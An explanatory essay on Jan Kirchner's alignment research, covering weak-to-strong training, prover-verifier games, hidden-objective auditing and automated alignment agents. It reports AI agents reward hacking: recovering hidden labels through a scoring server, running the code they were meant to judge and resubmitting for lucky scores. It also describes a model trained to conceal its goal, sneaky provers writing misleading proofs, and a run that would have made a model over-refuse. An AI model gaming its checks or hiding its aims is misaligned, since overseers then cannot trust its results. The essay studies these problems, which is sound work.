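Burns and colleagues point out two ways their set-up may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, and might reproduce those mistakes. The students had not learned to imitate small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors. Second, the students had read a lot of human text, which probably contained many of the answers in some form, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text. To partly check the second problem, the researchers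 had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, teach models that had learned from images without labels. These students still did much better than AlexNet.

I think these caveats limit the 80% figure more than the method. The experiment shows that a student model can outperform its teacher on questions people can already answer, and it gives researchers a figure to improve. Kirchner returned to that figure at Anthropic in a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to raise it.

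### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Weak-to-strong training is meant to get good behaviour from a model even where its supervisor is wrong, whereas Kirchner's other project on the team was meant to make the model's work easier to supervise. The idea of a weak judge checking a powerful but untrustworthy expert comes from interactive proofs, a subject in theoretical computer science. According to Aaronson, OpenAI talked about this idea when it first approached him.

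*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to grade-school maths. Kirchner and Yining Chen contributed equally and decided the order of their names by flipping a coin. Their co-authors were Harri Edwards, Leike, Nat McAleese and Yuri Burda. The paper has a note that Edwards, Leike and Burda did the work while at OpenAI but no such note for Kirchner, so he was probably still there when it came out in July 2024.

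The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People checking them under time pressure became slower and less accurate. The solutions had lost legibility, the paper's term for how easily someone can check whether a solution is correct.

To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Cem Anil and others had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores them. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Depending on its prompt, the prover is supposed to convince the verifier with either correct solutions (the "helpful" role) or wrong ones (the "sneaky" role).

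In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against this verifier by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. Both models return to their original state before the next round, so the only change is in the verifier's training examples, which now include the latest prover's misleading solutions.

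The reward that worked best depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its group. For a solution that scores 0.6 above average, it looks like this:

| Role | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sneaky | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Any solution that scores at or below average gets −1, whatever the role. In this example, an unconvincing solution is penalised more than a convincing one of the wrong kind, so the prover has a strong incentive to convince the verifier. When the researchers prioritised the role instead, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles. They suspect that the verifier could then learn to recognise these styles without learning to spot mistakes.

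In one late sneaky solution, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and arrives at $100 per flatmate. The only error is the division, which should give 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers tested this by training new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks, at least for the 8,000 training steps they tried. Two of the attacks still worked on the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that one, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become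 more robust.

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers excluded four contractors whose answers were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. The training therefore mostly preserved the original model's legibility, which was lost when the model was trained for correctness alone.

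The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. According to the abstract, people became worse at spotting errors in these solutions, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Learning or fatigue may have affected the result, as the paper acknowledges, and fatigue alone could make people worse at later rounds.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues thought the tax might be avoidable, because they had made the model use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the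 result into a readable proof. Their training method also needs problems with known answers, and they had tested it on only one fairly easy dataset.

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, of the Korean university KAIST, built this two-part version. They train a solver for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier, keeping the final answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and writes a solution supporting a different one. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward if it convinces the verifier, which discourages it from making mistakes look correct.

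Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI had, with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% for the translated solutions, but only 22.3% for their version of the original game. They note that the prover in that version could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

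The accuracy result is close to what the design guarantees, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee found that the translator's proofs became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

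## Anthropic and automated alignment research, 2024 to 2026

Kirchner's exact start date at Anthropic is unclear. They were probably still at OpenAI when the prover-verifier paper came out in July 2024, and had co-authored an Anthropic paper by March 2025. Leike had already joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024).

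The Foresight Institute lists the March 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* among Kirchner's work, along with the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The paper tested whether investigators can discover a goal that a model conceals. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to hide this. Four teams that knew nothing about the training then examined the model. Three identified the hidden objective. The fourth team, which did not, had no access to the model's weights or training data.

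### Posts on training and personal alignment

In June 2025 Kirchner published their first blog post since January 2023, a reply to an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist on what an AI assistant is. In Kirchner's summary, developers ask a network to predict what a helpful AI would say, although the original training text contained no such AI. The character is therefore only loosely defined, and later models fill it in from what people have since written about AI. For this reason, nostalgebraist blamed the AI safety community for publishing so many predictions of misaligned AI online.

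In the LessWrong version, posted as Jan, Kirchner objected that the essay underestimates what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Later training is no longer short compared with the first stage, and Kirchner thinks that enough reinforcement learning creates new circuitry. They wrote that it is tempting to think later training only turns some parts of the base model up and others down, because the simulator theory they had studied in 2022 would then still apply. As evidence of new circuitry, they wrote that researchers looking inside an assistant that is recommending a restaurant see circuits about restaurants and the neighbourhood, and none about predicting an AI's answer. But a model that was predicting an assistant's answer would need circuits about restaurants too, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

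On the second charge, Kirchner replied that LessWrong users had discussed this danger for years, that their posts are a tiny share of all the text about AI, and that not discussing the problem would not prevent it. The auditing study gives some reason to take the worry seriously. Its researchers first taught their model about flaws in reward models, and the model then exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded. However, they taught it this deliberately, using material far more concentrated than forum posts are in internet text. Kirchner conceded more on another complaint, that some people at AI companies spend too little time talking with the models.

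A month later, Kirchner described IAN v2, the successor to their 2021 assistant. It is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running in a folder of Kirchner's notes with instructions to act as their double. Kirchner wrote that companies train assistants towards vague, broadly shared values, whereas IAN v2 has to satisfy only one person. That person can correct it directly by accepting or rejecting each change it proposes to the notes. Kirchner added that this is not what "alignment" originally meant, though it is close to how people now use the word.

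The post also mentions that Kirchner is not allowed to write about confidential work, which may be one reason they have published few opinions on Anthropic's research. Kirchner's blog posts from April and May 2026 are about other topics, such as consumer surplus and suspense in a novel.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Kirchner and four colleagues reported a small version of the Superalignment team's plan for automated research, on a problem the team had posed in 2023. They had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise PGR, the share of the performance gap that a weak-to-strong method recovers. Jiaxin Wen and Liang Qiu contributed equally, and the other co-authors were Joe Benton and Leike. Part of the work took place in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers.

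The team chose this problem because a computer can grade the result. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Plain fine-tuning had done worst on this kind of task in 2023.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then started work, each in its own isolated workspace, with a shared forum for findings and a shared store for code. They could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days and 800 combined agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

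The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. The two researchers were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them. The agents could also request unlimited scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, used to choose between methods, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on fresh examples.

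Most of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, works out how far to trust the teacher on each example:

1. It collects the untrained strong model's own opinion, using several wordings and presenting the two answers in both orders.
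2. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on examples of this kind.
3. It combines the two with Bayes' rule and trains the student on the result.
4. It repeats the calculation with the student's new predictions in place of the original opinion.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is then (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73, so the student trains towards A even though the teacher prefers B.

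Each agent had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Nine agents without these suggestions soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score, but progressed more slowly and finished well below the agents given suggestions. More detailed guidance did harm, because agents given a fixed workflow rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the idea. The team saw this in development runs, which it did not repeat at full scale.

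### Whether the methods carry over

The team next tested two of the methods on judging whether solutions to maths problems and pieces of code are correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

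A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this its main criticism and reported that the winning method had failed outside the lab. Anthropic also calls the method used in the trial the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as the Bayesian method with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

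Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the production model's knowledge. They had it choose between A and B with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had not tried letting it reason first, which might have helped, so their explanation is plausible but untested. They also accept the broader criticism that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

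The agents also engaged in reward hacking. Some used patterns in the data that made the teacher unnecessary, some used the scoring server to recover hidden labels, and some ran the code they were supposed to train a student to judge. None of the researchers had predicted this, and the agents found new tricks after each patch. The team disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for the whole run.

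### Research that nobody can score

In May 2026 four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute challenged the larger plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They cite the April study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimise a measure and people interpret the results. They worry more about a later stage, when agents invent measures like PGR themselves and help make the case that a new model is safe.

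Such a case could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot give a very capable model the chance to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they depend on indirect evidence, and people make systematic errors in judging that evidence. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. If five safety tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous model, and their failures are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. That rate could be as high as once in ten if the tests share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same weights and training data to produce research with shared flaws that reviewers will have trouble spotting.

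Wen and colleagues had offered a partial answer in April, suggesting that a weak-to-strong method that worked in every domain could help train agents on research that has no score. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation one of the two leading options, along with scalable oversight. But they point out that researchers would have to predict whether it had worked, because they cannot measure performance on these tasks. The April results do not solve this problem. The best method transferred to maths and code, but the team could tell only because those tasks have correct answers.

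### Ten alignment failures

Kirchner's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), again addressed problems that researchers can measure. Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, Wen was at UC Berkeley, and the paper gives Kirchner's affiliation as Anthropic.

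For each failure, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. The score on a benchmark is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a poor result on any one benchmark lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 80%, 60% and 10% of three gaps scores 36%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method that makes no progress on one of the gaps scores zero.

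| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model in the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
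| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
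| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 2× |

The largest step up in model size is for power seeking, a factor of 4.7 from a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey compiled by other agents. For every idea, an agent wrote a short paper explaining the method before it knew the result, so that people could follow what it had tried and it could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Approved methods got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

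For all ten failures, the winning methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on the larger models. Models trained with them did better than the untrained models in almost all the tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model improvises a conversation to provoke bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on the two the agents had not seen.

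Chen and colleagues write that the methods preserve general capability, but their appendices weaken this claim. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, the team recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might do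 better. On deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference over 30 pairs of runs. Giving five agents five different ideas made no measurable difference either, which is surprising given the April results. On jailbreaks, the agents settled on one family of techniques within about 20 methods. The agents in this study had all read the same literature survey and could extend one another's code, which may have led them to similar methods.

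The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that do try.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had used the same test to choose its data, which probably inflated the result, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic's full training also has to cover much more than these ten failures.

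Chen and colleagues answer Bowkis and colleagues by noting that a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. But people still have to decide what to measure. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points, against 21.6 for the eventual winner, but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The team had added a check for this in advance, and without it the agents would have won by making the model less useful. Rare or new failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents nothing to optimise. The team also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
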